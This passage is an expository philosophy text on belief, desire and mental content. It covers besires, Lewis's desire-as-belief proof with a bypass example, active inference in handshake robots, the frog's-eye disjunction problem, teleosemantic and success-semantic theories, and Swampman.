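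Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, compares such pains to spam. They disturb attention and sleep with demands that the person has already dealt with or can do nothing about, so it is reasonable to silence them with a painkiller. The philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward had already objected to this kind of explanation in 2019. They argued that it implies people take a painkiller only after finding that nothing more can be done for the body, whereas people often take one at once. On their view, an unpleasant experience is a command about itself, with the content "Less of me!"

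Martínez replies that people also avoid other experiences quickly and without reflection. People with a phobia of spiders spend less time than others looking at pictures of spiders, yet no psychologist concludes that seeing a spider is a command to stop seeing it. They fear the spider, and they look away because of a separate habit of coping with anxiety. Similarly, studies of pain find that some patients treat pain as a passing nuisance, while others, who tend to be more anxious, mainly try to avoid feeling it.

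He also doubts that evolution would produce a state with the function of ending itself. Such a state would resemble a machine, invented by Marvin Minsky and built by Claude Shannon, that only switched itself off when someone switched it on. Ending a pain helped our ancestors survive only when they ended it by letting an injury heal or by avoiding one. If a state's function determines what it commands, as Millikan holds, the command in a pain concerns the injury.

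## Could a desire be a kind of belief?

Moral beliefs seem to motivate people differently from pain, which makes a person feel driven to act whether or not she thinks she should. When a woman concludes that she ought to visit her father in hospital, the conclusion itself seems to make her go. Some philosophers think it does, and hold that it is both a belief and a motive. J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" for such a state.

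### Besires

Besires would explain how moral judgements can be beliefs and also motivate the people who make them, as many people think they do. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs because they can be true or false and people revise them in response to evidence and argument. But according to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief cannot motivate anyone without a separate desire. Tanyi lists John McDowell and David McNaughton among the philosophers who have defended besires. A besire would be like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, except that its holder could also reason from it, as one can from any belief.

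The main evidence against besires comes from people who believe they ought to do something but aren't moved to do it, like the depressed people in Smith's argument. Suppose after months of exhausting visits the woman still believes she ought to go, but no longer feels any inclination to. Smith would say she has lost the desire to go but kept the belief that she ought to. A defender of besires could reply that she no longer believes it, but this is hard to accept if she has no doubts and still feels guilty about staying at home. A more plausible reply is that exhaustion is blocking the besire's tendency to move her. But she would behave the same way if she had lost a separate desire, so the defender needs some further sign that the tendency is still there.

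Many moral beliefs also seem unable to motivate anyone. You may believe that a stranger in another country ought to apologise to his sister without being inclined to do anything about it. *Are all normative judgements desire-like?* uses judgements about other people to argue that at most some judgements about what ought to happen are desires.

Jacobson-Horowitz (2006), in *Motivational Cognitivism and the Argument from Direction of Fit*, accepts that moral beliefs have both directions of fit and argues that which one dominates depends on our purpose. When we ask whether the woman's belief is true, the usual direction for beliefs dominates, because if she has no such duty, her belief is mistaken. When she reasons about what to do, the other direction dominates, because the reasons a belief provides get their authority from what the belief is about, and this one is about something she must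 do. This explains how one state could be true or false and still require action. It doesn't explain the exhausted daughter, who recognises what is required of her but stays at home.

*A State of Besire* (2021) proposes hope as a non-moral example of a besire. If a novelist who has sold 20 copies hopes to win the Nobel Prize, his hope is groundless, but a mere desire for the prize would not be. His hope will probably survive strong evidence that he won't win, as a desire would, but vanish when the committee names someone else, as a belief would. Hope is also more than a belief plus a desire, according to the paper. Vera and Alex each receive a lottery ticket, and both want to win and think it unlikely. Alex looks forward to the draw and thinks about what he would buy, while Vera refuses to get her hopes up. But a Humean can say that Alex differs from Vera only in how much he dwells on winning.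 A stubborn belief can also survive strong evidence and give way to proof, as the novelist's hope does, so this pattern does not show that a state is partly a desire. And even if hope is a besire, Alex's hope is not an example of a belief that moves someone by itself, because he does not believe that he will win.

### Lewis's proof

Perhaps desires are beliefs about what would be good. We can test this idea with decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, because it treats both belief and desire as matters of degree. A person's *credence* in a claim is her degree of belief in it, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). We can put her desires on the same scale. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good.

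David Lewis argued in 1988 that the thesis leads to contradiction, and gave a simpler proof in 1996. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) restates the argument. Let A be any claim, such as "the council will build a bypass", and let G be the claim that A is good. C(G) is a villager's credence in G, C(G | A) is her credence in G given that A is true, and V(A) is how much she desires A.

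1. According to the thesis, V(A) = C(G), both now and after she learns something new.
2. Learning that A is true should not change how much she desires A.
3. Once she has learned A, her credence in G is C(G | A), so by the thesis that is also how much she then desires A.
4. So C(G | A) = C(G).

Step 2 relies on V(A) being a measure of how welcome A would be if it were true. Learning that A is true should therefore not change V(A), even though people often stop wanting what they already have. Step 4 means that A and G must be *independent*, so that learning one would not affect her credence in the other. But their independence may not last.

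Suppose the villager begins with a credence of ½ that the council will build the bypass and ½ that the bypass is good, and treats the two as independent. A friend on the council then tells her that at least one of these claims is true, but not which. This rules out the possibility that both are false and leaves the other three possibilities equally likely.

| Possibility | Credence at first | Credence after the news |
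|---|---|---|
| Built and good | ¼ | ⅓ |
| Built and not good | ¼ | ⅓ |
| Not built and good | ¼ | ⅓ |
| Not built and not good | ¼ | 0 |

Her credence that the bypass is good is now ⅔, so by the thesis she desires it to degree ⅔. But the bypass is good in only one of the two cases where the council builds it, so her credence that it is good *given* that the council builds it is still ½. If she learns that the council will build it, the thesis implies that her desire falls to ½, although by step 2 it should not change.

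Other news can produce a wider gap. If the friend had told her that the two claims were not both true, her credence in G would have been ⅓, but her credence in G given A would have been 0. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that gaps this large also defeat weaker versions of the thesis, on which desire is only close to the credence or proportional to it.

### Replies to Lewis

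In *Defending desire-as-belief*, Price (1989) changes the equation to V(A) = C(G | A), which identifies the desire for A with the credence that A is good *given* A. The villager's desire then starts at ½ and stays there after her friend's news and after she learns that the council will build the bypass. This removes the contradiction. It is also a sensible measure of desire, because someone who wonders how much she wants a bypass is thinking about what it would be like to have one.

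Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, makes a related proposal that allows for degrees of goodness: a rational person desires a thing as much as she expects it to be good. If the villager thinks that a bypass, once built, has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 70 per cent chance of being worth 2, she desires it to degree 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. If the only possible values are 1 for good and 0 for not good, this gives the same result as Price's equation. But Broome thinks that Humeans should accept his principle too. A Humean can say, for example, that the villager counts a bypass as good because she wants what it would bring. Desires can therefore match expectations of goodness exactly without being beliefs.

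Hájek and Pettit keep the original equation but question whether G stays the same. On some theories of ethics, "the bypass is good" means something like "I approve of the bypass", so what a person says with it depends on her state of mind. When the friend's news changes the villager's state of mind, the words may express a different claim, and her credence in that claim may still match her desire. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. If G can be a different claim for every state of mind, one can nearly always find some claim with the right credence, but nothing makes it the claim that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that established theories of ethics do identify the claim.

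Their reply is more convincing for "right" than for "good". Many philosophers think that the right act for a doctor is the one with the best prospects given what she believes, so it is natural that the claim changes when her beliefs do. If "good" also changed its meaning with each new piece of evidence, it would be hard to describe the villager as changing her mind about a single question. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can still treat a difference in approval as a sign that someone has gone wrong. That gives these people something to discuss, but not a claim that one accepts and the other rejects.

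Bradley and List instead restrict what the person can learn to ordinary facts, as opposed to facts about what is good. They divide each way the world might be into these two parts. Suppose the villager's credence in each combination is her credence in the first part multiplied by her credence in the second. Then learning ordinary facts never changes her credences about goodness, and A and G remain independent. The friend's news breaks the restriction because it is partly about what the council will do and partly about what is good.

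They add that once someone learns such a mixed fact, there is no longer a reason to insist on step 2. Their example is an athlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump. She would prefer athletic merit to depend more on jumping than on sprinting. If she learned, to her surprise, that she will sprint well, she might prefer the opposite. Her evaluation depends on what she expects to happen, and this doesn't seem irrational.

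Mixed evidence is common in ordinary life. If the villager trusts the council's judgement, its decision to build is evidence that a bypass is good, so A and G were never independent. A defender of desire-as-belief will therefore often have to give up step 2, unless she adopts Price's equation. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) argues that the proof depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles. Even if the proof is sound, it rules out only one simple equation, and desires can still be beliefs about the good in Price's form.

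### Goals as predictions

Some neuroscientists would turn desires into beliefs in a different way, by treating a goal as a prediction that action makes true. According to *predictive processing* theories, the brain constantly predicts the signals its senses will send and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. It can reduce a mismatch, or *prediction error*, by revising the prediction or by acting so that the prediction comes true. Theories of *active inference*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, explain action in the second way. On this view, to pick up a mug, the brain predicts the sensations of a hand already holding it, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive.

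Imagine a robot that shakes hands in this way. It expects the handshake to follow a certain movement, and one setting determines how far it revises that expectation when its partner moves differently. If it revises the expectation completely, it follows its partner and the handshake is limp. If it hardly revises the expectation, it forces its partner's hand through the expected movement and the handshake is firm.

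Suppose it expects the two hands to be 100 cm above the floor, but its partner is holding them at 90 cm. In a simplified version of the theory, the robot's new expectation is the height *x* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

w(x − 100)² + (x − 90)²

The first term grows as x moves away from the 100 cm the robot expected, and the second grows as x moves away from the 90 cm it senses. The weight *w* determines how much the first term counts. The sum is smallest when x = (100w + 90) / (w + 1). If w is 4, then x is 98, so the robot lowers its expectation by 2 cm and its motors push the hands up towards 98 cm, which would remove the other 8 cm of the error. If w is ¼, then x is 92, so the robot lowers its expectation by 8 cm and its motors push to remove only 2 cm.

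Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, tested a fuller version of this mechanism on a real humanoid robot. They trained a neural network to move the robot's arms in several patterns and to switch between them with certain probabilities. While the robot was moving, an experimenter took hold of it and tried to push it from one pattern into another. The network's weights stayed fixed, but it adjusted its inner estimates to minimise *free energy*, which here is the prediction error plus w times the gap between the probability distribution it expected and the one it inferred after sensing. The experimenter needed more force when w was larger. He also needed more force to produce a switch that the robot had not learned, since the network could not easily infer what he was trying to do.

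The resistance does not have to come from stiff joints. *Towards hybrid primary intersubjectivity* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which the robot imposed its own movement when its expectation was strong and adapted when it was weak, even though its physical capacity to yield stayed constant. The setting also matters when two robots imitate each other. In the simulations in *Leading or Following?* (2021), the robot with the larger w tended to lead.

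If direction of fit depends on which side tends to change, these robots have it to varying degrees. The same expectation behaves more like a map when w is small and more like a blueprint when w is large. However, a belief does not become a desire just because it resists change. Someone who refuses to give up a false belief about the height of Everest does not try to change the mountain. The robot's expectation makes itself true only because it also controls the motors. And if direction of fit is defined by norms, as in Laitinen's definition, the split between 2 cm and 8 cm shows only how the error gets corrected, not which correction is right.

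### Does active inference abolish desire?

If brains only try to avoid prediction errors, it is hard to see why people don't shut themselves in a dark, silent room, where every prediction would come true. The usual answer is that animals have built-in predictions that they will be fed, warm and safe. A hungry animal in a dark room keeps predicting a full stomach, and it can remove the resulting error only by going out to eat. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that desires in general are webs of such predictions, so a single kind of state serves as both belief and desire. Whether a prediction moves someone to act depends on its *precision*, the weight the brain gives it relative to the evidence, much like w in the robot.

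Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one state cannot be both a belief and a desire at once. A person reaching for a mug has to represent both that her hand is by her side and that it is to be at the mug. The more weight a prediction gets, the less the evidence against it gets. The firm robot has this problem, since its single estimate is 98 cm while the hands are at 90. Defenders of the theory accept that the brain turns down its perception of a movement until the movement is complete. But people can watch their own hand as they reach and correct its path when something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues also point to addicts who expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel compelled to take it. They allow that some levels of the brain may not separate belief from desire, but argue that this cannot be true of every level.

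The philosopher Colin Klein adds a problem about learning. For the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" to make someone drink, it has to persist despite contrary evidence. Otherwise, a thirsty person could simply stop predicting that she will drink. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change. It could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would then need exceptions for every other situation she might meet. If desires are separate from beliefs, she can keep her beliefs about thirst and stop wanting the water.

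Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, defend the theory differently from Clark. They grant that its mathematics contains no term called "desire", but argue that some of its terms play the role that people ordinarily give to desires. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain how by distinguishing two versions of the theory. The older one relies on optimistic predictions that resist revision, and has the problems that Yon and Klein describe. In the newer one, from 2015, an agent compares plans by how much each would reduce its uncertainty and how close each would bring it to the outcomes it prefers. The agent's information about its surroundings is in two tables of probabilities, and its preferred outcomes are in a third.

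Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it comes to expect blue, while its table of preferences still favours red. It can therefore expect one thing and want another, which the single-state theory could not explain. Friston and others call the preferences "prior beliefs", but in this literature a "belief" is just a probability distribution, which can serve as a forecast or as a target. This also answers an objection from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, discussed in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, that desires are not predictions because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. If the agent uses its distribution over colours only as a target, the distribution is not false just because everything is blue.

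A separate table is not enough if the agent updates its preferences in the same way as its expectations. In one model that Junker and colleagues discuss, the agent comes to prefer whatever it has encountered most often, so an agent that runs into obstacles more often than it reaches its goal ends up seeking obstacles. They compare this agent to a visitor in an Italian village who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that he must like it and eats it for the rest of his life. Real people can tell after one bite that they dislike a dish, however often they expect to be served it. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory needs a separate way of learning what is valuable. With that addition, the theory would no longer explain everything by prediction alone.

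Researchers have more recently looked for that value in feelings. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, start from predictions that a body must fulfil to survive, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5 °C. The brain gives these predictions high precision, and people feel departures from some of them as urgent needs. Kiverstein and colleagues extend the idea to habits and skills, so that missing one's morning coffee can also feel like something to put right. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary. On his account, desire is a chain of inferences that begins with how the agent is faring emotionally and ends with its confidence in a particular plan. He also gives a role to holding back. For example, a honeybee can watch a dance to the end before it flies, whereas a bacterium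 moves as soon as it detects a chemical.

Both proposals help explain why one prediction motivates a person to act and another doesn't. But feelings can do this only if they reflect how well things are going for the person, which is different from how likely events are. Krupnik's agents also choose plans partly by their prior preferences. Such an agent can expect to stay hungry and still look for food, so it has states that play the directive role, even if the theory calls them beliefs.

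## What settles what a representation is about, and when it is wrong?

Even if we know that an agent uses its table of colours as a forecast and not as a target, we still have to explain why the table is about colours. We cannot say whether a forecast is mistaken until we know what it is about.

Philosophers usually approach this problem with the example of a frog, which snaps at passing flies but also at a lead pellet flicked past it. The frog's brain might be representing a fly, or food, or just something small, dark and moving. If it represents a fly or food, the frog that snaps at the pellet has made a mistake, but in the last case it saw correctly and was unlucky.

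The example comes from an experiment by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of the frog. One group of fibres fired when a small object, darker than its background, entered their part of the visual field and moved about. These fibres did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark object or to a change in the general lighting. They also stayed silent when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers. They fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but stopped when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also reported that a frog will starve among motionless food, and that any small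 moving object can fool it. Each fibre belongs to a cell in the retina, and the dispute is about what that cell's firing represents.

### Why correlation is not enough

Perhaps the cell represents whatever its firing correlates with most reliably. Suppose the cell fires 1,000 times beside a pond. A fly sets it off 700 times, some other edible insect 200 times and a drifting seed 90 times, and 10 firings have no outside cause.

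| Proposed content | Firings when it is true | Probability given a firing |
|---|---|---|
| A fly is there | 700 | 0.70 |
| Food is there | 900 | 0.90 |
| Something small, dark and moving is there | 990 | 0.99 |
| Something small, dark and moving is there, or the cell has misfired | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Every fly beside this pond is food, and all the food there is small, dark and moving, so each content in the table is true whenever the one above it is. A wider condition is always at least as probable as a narrower one that it includes. A rule that picks the most probable content will therefore keep widening the content until it reaches the last row, which is true at every possible firing. Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, because the rule can always add another "or".

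Shea points out that a brain state usually correlates most strongly with other brain states, and that animals sometimes rely on weak correlations. A sign that only slightly raises the chance that a predator is nearby may still be worth acting on.

Reversing the rule does not help much. In 1999 Rupert proposed that a thought about a natural kind refers to the kind whose members most reliably cause it, however common they are. If the frog's cell fired at nine in ten of the seeds that drift past but only seven in ten of the flies, a rule like this would imply that the cell represents seeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar case. A child who has met few pigs may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing one, even though the thought isn't about the question.

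### Dretske and the function of indicating

Dretske tried to keep the link with correlation while allowing for mistakes. In his 1981 theory, a state carries the information that a condition holds only if the probability of the condition, given the state, is 1. This correlation has to hold during learning. If someone learns to recognise dogs and a fox later sets off the same state, the state is in error. Fodor objected that a fox would also have set it off during training, had one appeared, so the training fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog". Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "dog" would explain the content of one mind by the content of another. It is also hard to say when learning stops.

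From 1986 Dretske held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which allows for error because things can fail to perform their functions. He tested the idea on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which also takes them down into mud that is low in oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but are working perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The frog's cell has the same problem, because it indicates food only by indicating something small, dark and moving, which it indicates only through a pattern of light on the retina.

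Dretske answered that an animal represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. No fixed list of nearer signals would then be an equally good candidate for what the animal's state represents. On this view, a frog whose cell detects prey in only one inborn way represents nothing determinate, so it isn't mistaken when it responds to the pellet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), this requirement seems to rule out error in any inborn system of perception, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

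Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that the attempt to combine correlation with function fails. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, presents Dretske with a dilemma. If Dretske requires perfect correlation during learning, hardly any real learning will qualify, because animals make mistakes while they learn. If he accepts a weaker correlation, then "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck" all fit to some degree. Buckner proposes that a representation is about whatever the animal tends to track better over time as it corrects its own failed predictions. A bird that pecked at pellets, found them inedible and gradually learned to tell them from insects would have been representing prey all along. A frog that never improves gives no such evidence, and Buckner thinks the more modest contents suit inflexible animals like frogs.

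### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory uses neither learning nor function. He starts from the thought that foxes can make us think "dog" only because dogs can, whereas dogs would still do so if foxes could not. On his account, a state X means *dog* if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. If anything else causes X, it does so only because dogs do, and the reverse is not true.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

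The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. They came to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food, but salivation does not mean *food*.

We can apply the theory to the frog by supposing that one link breaks at a time. If flies turned white, they would no longer set off the cell, but pellets still would. If small, dark, moving things in general stopped setting off the cell, flies would no longer set it off either. The effect of flies therefore depends on the effect of small, dark, moving things, and not the other way round. So the cell is about small, dark, moving things, and the frog that snaps at the pellet has made no error.

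Unfortunately, the same reasoning can go a step further. If small, dark things stopped casting their usual pattern of light on the retina, they would no longer set off the cell, though the pattern still would. The cell would then be about the frog's own retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this objection for thoughts about dogs, on the admittedly unrealistic assumption that dogs affect us through a single sensory pattern. The assumption is much closer to the truth for the frog's cell. Dogs actually affect us through many patterns, such as a bark or the sight of a tail, but then there may be no single link on which all the others depend. By this reasoning, the thought would then mean nothing.

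Another problem is that an electrode could make the cell fire whether or not anything outside could. But the most serious objection is that the theory may assume what it sets out to explain. If foxes cause X only because dogs do, the natural explanation is that we mistake foxes for dogs, and we can do that only if X already means *dog*.

### Food, or something small and dark?

For Millikan, the consumer of the cell's signal is the mechanism that aims the tongue. That mechanism fed frogs in the past because there was food where the tongue went, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time. It is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. On this view, the signal is not about light or the retina, since neither feeds a frog.

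Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general formula. Suppose a mechanism whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. For the frog, B is the snap, E is getting food into its stomach, and C is that food is within reach.

The formula allows for frequent error, just as the eyeblink reflex can have a function that it seldom performs. Papineau argues that even if vervet monkeys were so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their "eagle" calls, the calls would still mean that there is an eagle. An action that succeeds by luck does not make a belief true. If a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way, its belief about the stream has still not performed its function.

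However, the theory has more difficulty allowing for a representation that has *always* been false. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that colour experience could be like this. If nothing is coloured, our colour experiences misrepresent things in the same way every time. Millikan, Dretske and Fodor all have trouble with this possibility, because they explain content by some connection with the thing represented. How heavily this counts against them depends on how seriously one takes the idea that nothing is coloured.

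A different worry is that Millikan's contents are too specific. A diseased fly does the frog no good, and neither does a healthy fly with a crow beside it. Past snaps helped only when neither problem arose, so the cell might seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no information about infections or crows. But if most flies by the pond are healthy, a small dark speck is a fairly good sign of healthy food too. Papineau's formula handles the case better, because the tongue's mechanism has done its own job once the food is in the stomach. Similarly, the heart has done its job once it has pumped the blood, even if the lungs supplied no oxygen.

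Most human representations are learned, which makes their functions harder to identify. Shea agrees with Millikan that an inborn mechanism for recognising faces can give a baby a state whose function is to track its father. But suppose you hear a loon, a water bird, and learn to recognise its call. The general ability to learn patterns did not evolve for recognising loons, and its function does not settle whether your new state is about loons, that particular loon or a pattern of sound.

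Karen Neander looks instead at the producer, which here is the frog's visual system. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the system evolved to produce it *in response to*. The frog's eye responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It cannot respond to how nutritious they are, so evolution cannot have selected it for doing so. The cell's firing therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog is right about the pellet. Neander still counts it as misrepresentation when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs.

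Neander's theory needs an extra clause to rule out visual representations being about light, since the eye responds to light as well as to objects. She says that evolution favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. Critics including Price and Artiga doubt that this clause is consistent with the rest of the theory. The theory also covers only the senses. Thoughts about tomorrow need another explanation, because tomorrow has not caused them.

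Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how the two approaches differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see something red. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. For Millikan, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way. Price defends this verdict by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk happily towards it. Neander's theory, on which the kimu represent red, predicts this without further assumptions.

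The pellet is a similar case. If the frog's cell represents something small, dark and moving, that explains why the frog snaps at the pellet. If it represents food, that explains why snapping is usually worthwhile and what has gone wrong this time. Both sides accept the same facts about what sets off the cell and why frogs have it, so further experiments on the cell are unlikely to settle the matter. Fodor went further, arguing that if all the small, dark, moving things around a frog were flies, snapping at flies would be as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and natural selection could not determine which of them the frog was after. In *Against Darwinism*, he accordingly calls it a "bold speculation" that what a frog's snap is aimed at reduces to what natural selection favoured it for catching.

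Other philosophers have tried to combine the answers. Nicholas Agar proposes "small, dark, moving frog food". Martínez prefers something like "fly", because flies are the natural kind in which being small, dark, moving and nutritious regularly go together. Karl Bergman argues that the frog's content is indeterminate in a mild way that resembles vagueness, but that the content of human beliefs need not be. This seems the most reasonable view of the frog, since nothing it does depends on the difference between these contents. Human thoughts leave less room for indeterminacy, because a person can agree that a pellet is small, dark and moving but deny that it is food.

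### Maps in the frog's brain

The frog's brain also represents *where* the fly is, and its layout matters for this. Lettvin and colleagues found that the fibres of the optic nerve end in four orderly sheets in a part of the brain called the tectum, one sheet for each main kind of fibre. Neighbouring points on a sheet correspond to neighbouring points on the retina, and the four maps line up with one another. When the experimenters cut the nerve in a few frogs, the fibres grew back to their old places in about three months.

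According to *structural* theories of content, states represent things by sharing a structure with them, as the toy car's groove does with the road. The sheets in the tectum fit this idea well. But these theories don't help with the pellet, because places on a sheet correspond to the places of pellets just as they do to the places of flies.

The standard objection is that such correspondences are too easy to find. Five pebbles on a table can be paired with any five ponds, in any order. If we call two pebbles "linked" when a stream joins their ponds, the links among the pebbles match the streams exactly, but the pebbles are not a map of the ponds. The same can be done with any two sets of the same size. Ruling out made-up relations such as "linked" would help, but even ordinary likeness is not enough to settle what a representation is about. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her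 identical twin, Trudy, but it shows Judy because Judy was in front of the camera.

Shea's solution is to count only correspondences that the animal uses, and he applied it to the rat's place cells. The frog clearly uses its map. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry turned frogs' eyes upside down, and when the frogs could see again, they struck downwards at prey above them. Almost any theory will count that as an error about where the prey is. But the frog's use of the map to aim its tongue singles out this correspondence from all the others, so structure here is part of a theory of function rather than a rival to it.

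### Success semantics

Millikan and Papineau tie the truth of the frog's signal to the success of its snap. In 1927, the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested something similar for beliefs. His example was a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Refusing them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so one might call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous.

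In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed this into *success semantics*. On this view, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes together with a desire will fulfil that desire. Suppose you want milk and a belief causes you to go to the fridge. You will get milk if there is some in the fridge, so your belief is that there is milk in the fridge. If we treat the frog's hunger as a desire and its signal as a belief, the signal is about food and is false when the pellet triggers it.

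The theory explains the correctness of beliefs by the satisfaction of desires, so it needs to say what satisfies a desire. The obvious definition, that a desire is satisfied by whatever it would lead someone to bring about if her beliefs were true, is circular. Suppose a woman walks to the fridge. She may want milk and believe it is in the fridge, or she may want a hammer and believe it is there. Either pair of contents explains her walk, and the two definitions together do not determine which pair is right.

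Chandler, in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, describes Whyte's three-step account of what fixes the contents of desires and beliefs. First, Whyte identifies what satisfies some desires from what both extinguishes them and reinforces the behaviour they caused. Reinforcement is needed because a punch in the stomach might end your wish for lunch, but it will not encourage you to do the same thing tomorrow. Second, these desires fix the contents of some beliefs. Third, those beliefs fix the contents of the remaining desires. Chandler argues that this strategy cannot deliver the results Whyte needs.

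Papineau avoids the circle by saying that a desire is for whatever effect led evolution or learning to favour it. This works for hunger, but not directly for a new desire such as John's wish to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia. Papineau could reply that the new desire is made up of concepts that got their contents from simpler beliefs and desires, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he would still have to work out the details. Success semantics can therefore escape the circle, but Papineau's version does so by becoming a form of teleosemantics.

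The word "guarantees" raises a further problem. If you slip on the way to the fridge, you get no milk, even though there is milk inside. The theory seems to imply that you had a false belief about the floor, or that your belief about the milk was partly about the floor. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* argues that the principle, properly understood, has neither implication. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) holds that revised versions of the theory have unsolved problems.

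Partial beliefs are another difficulty. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* describes Ida, who is only 50 per cent confident of some claim. She accepts a free bet that pays $500 if the claim is false, so her action succeeds when the claim she half believes is false. Defenders reply that we should consider only what she would do if she fully believed the claim, but the paper rejects this reply. Success may still be good evidence of what someone believes, even if it does not define it.

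### A frog with no past

Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a frog. The copy snaps at flies and catches them. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the theories of Millikan, Papineau and Neander its cells have no functions and represent nothing. This conclusion may be acceptable for a frog, but it is harder to accept for a person. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined the same accident producing a copy of himself, now known as *Swampman*. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did, yet on these theories he has no beliefs or desires. The conclusion is even harder to accept if he is conscious, because a tomato would presumably *look* red to him, and that seems to be a way of representing it.

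Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about imaginary cases are a poor guide to what representation is. In 1700 people could imagine water that was not H₂O, but such a thing was never possible. Likewise, being able to imagine a Swampman with beliefs does not show that one is possible. Papineau replies that such a Swampman may be possible, but that his theory concerns only what representation is in the actual world. Peter Schulte objects that anyone who allows this possibility can no longer claim to reduce representation to something else. Other philosophers, such as Bence Nanay, remove history from the theory. Nanay holds that a part of an animal has the function of doing something if doing it *would* help the animal survive and reproduce, though this account has drawn heavy criticism.

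Shea's reply requires less history than Millikan's theory does. We use representations to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and nothing yet counts as success for the copy when it first appears. But once it has eaten a few flies, snapping has helped to keep it alive, and its cells can represent something for the same reason as any other frog's. The odd result, that its cells represent nothing, therefore holds only for the first moments of its existence. The result is still odd in Swampman's case, because his first thought would seem to him to be about something.

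## How is a complex feature attributed to a thing?

A frog that sees a fly represents some feature, whether that is being food or being small and dark. It is less clear whether the frog also represents the particular fly that has the feature. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that someone secretly replaces the fly, Fred, with an identical one. This changes the content of the frog's visual state if the state is about Fred, but not if it represents only that some fly is passing.

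People do seem to see particular things. In *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, Quilty-Dunn and Green describe a bright chartreuse chameleon that turns a dull seaweed green when startled. The viewer sees a single animal change colour, so vision must keep track of the animal separately from the colours it attributes to the animal. As with the detective's record, reference and attribution can fail separately. Someone may see the chameleon as blue under odd lighting, which is a failure of attribution. Someone who hallucinates a chameleon refers to nothing, so they haven't got any animal's colour wrong.

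### Burge's "that so-and-so"

Tyler Burge holds that every perception involves both reference and attribution. According to a review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one element of a perceptual state singles out a particular thing, and another attributes a kind, property or relation to it. The content resembles the phrase "that green body" rather than the sentence "That body is green". In the phrase, "green" helps to pick out the body, whereas in the sentence, "that body" has already picked it out and "green" adds a claim about it. Burge thinks that attribution in perception always helps to pick something out, and that only thought can make the separate claim.

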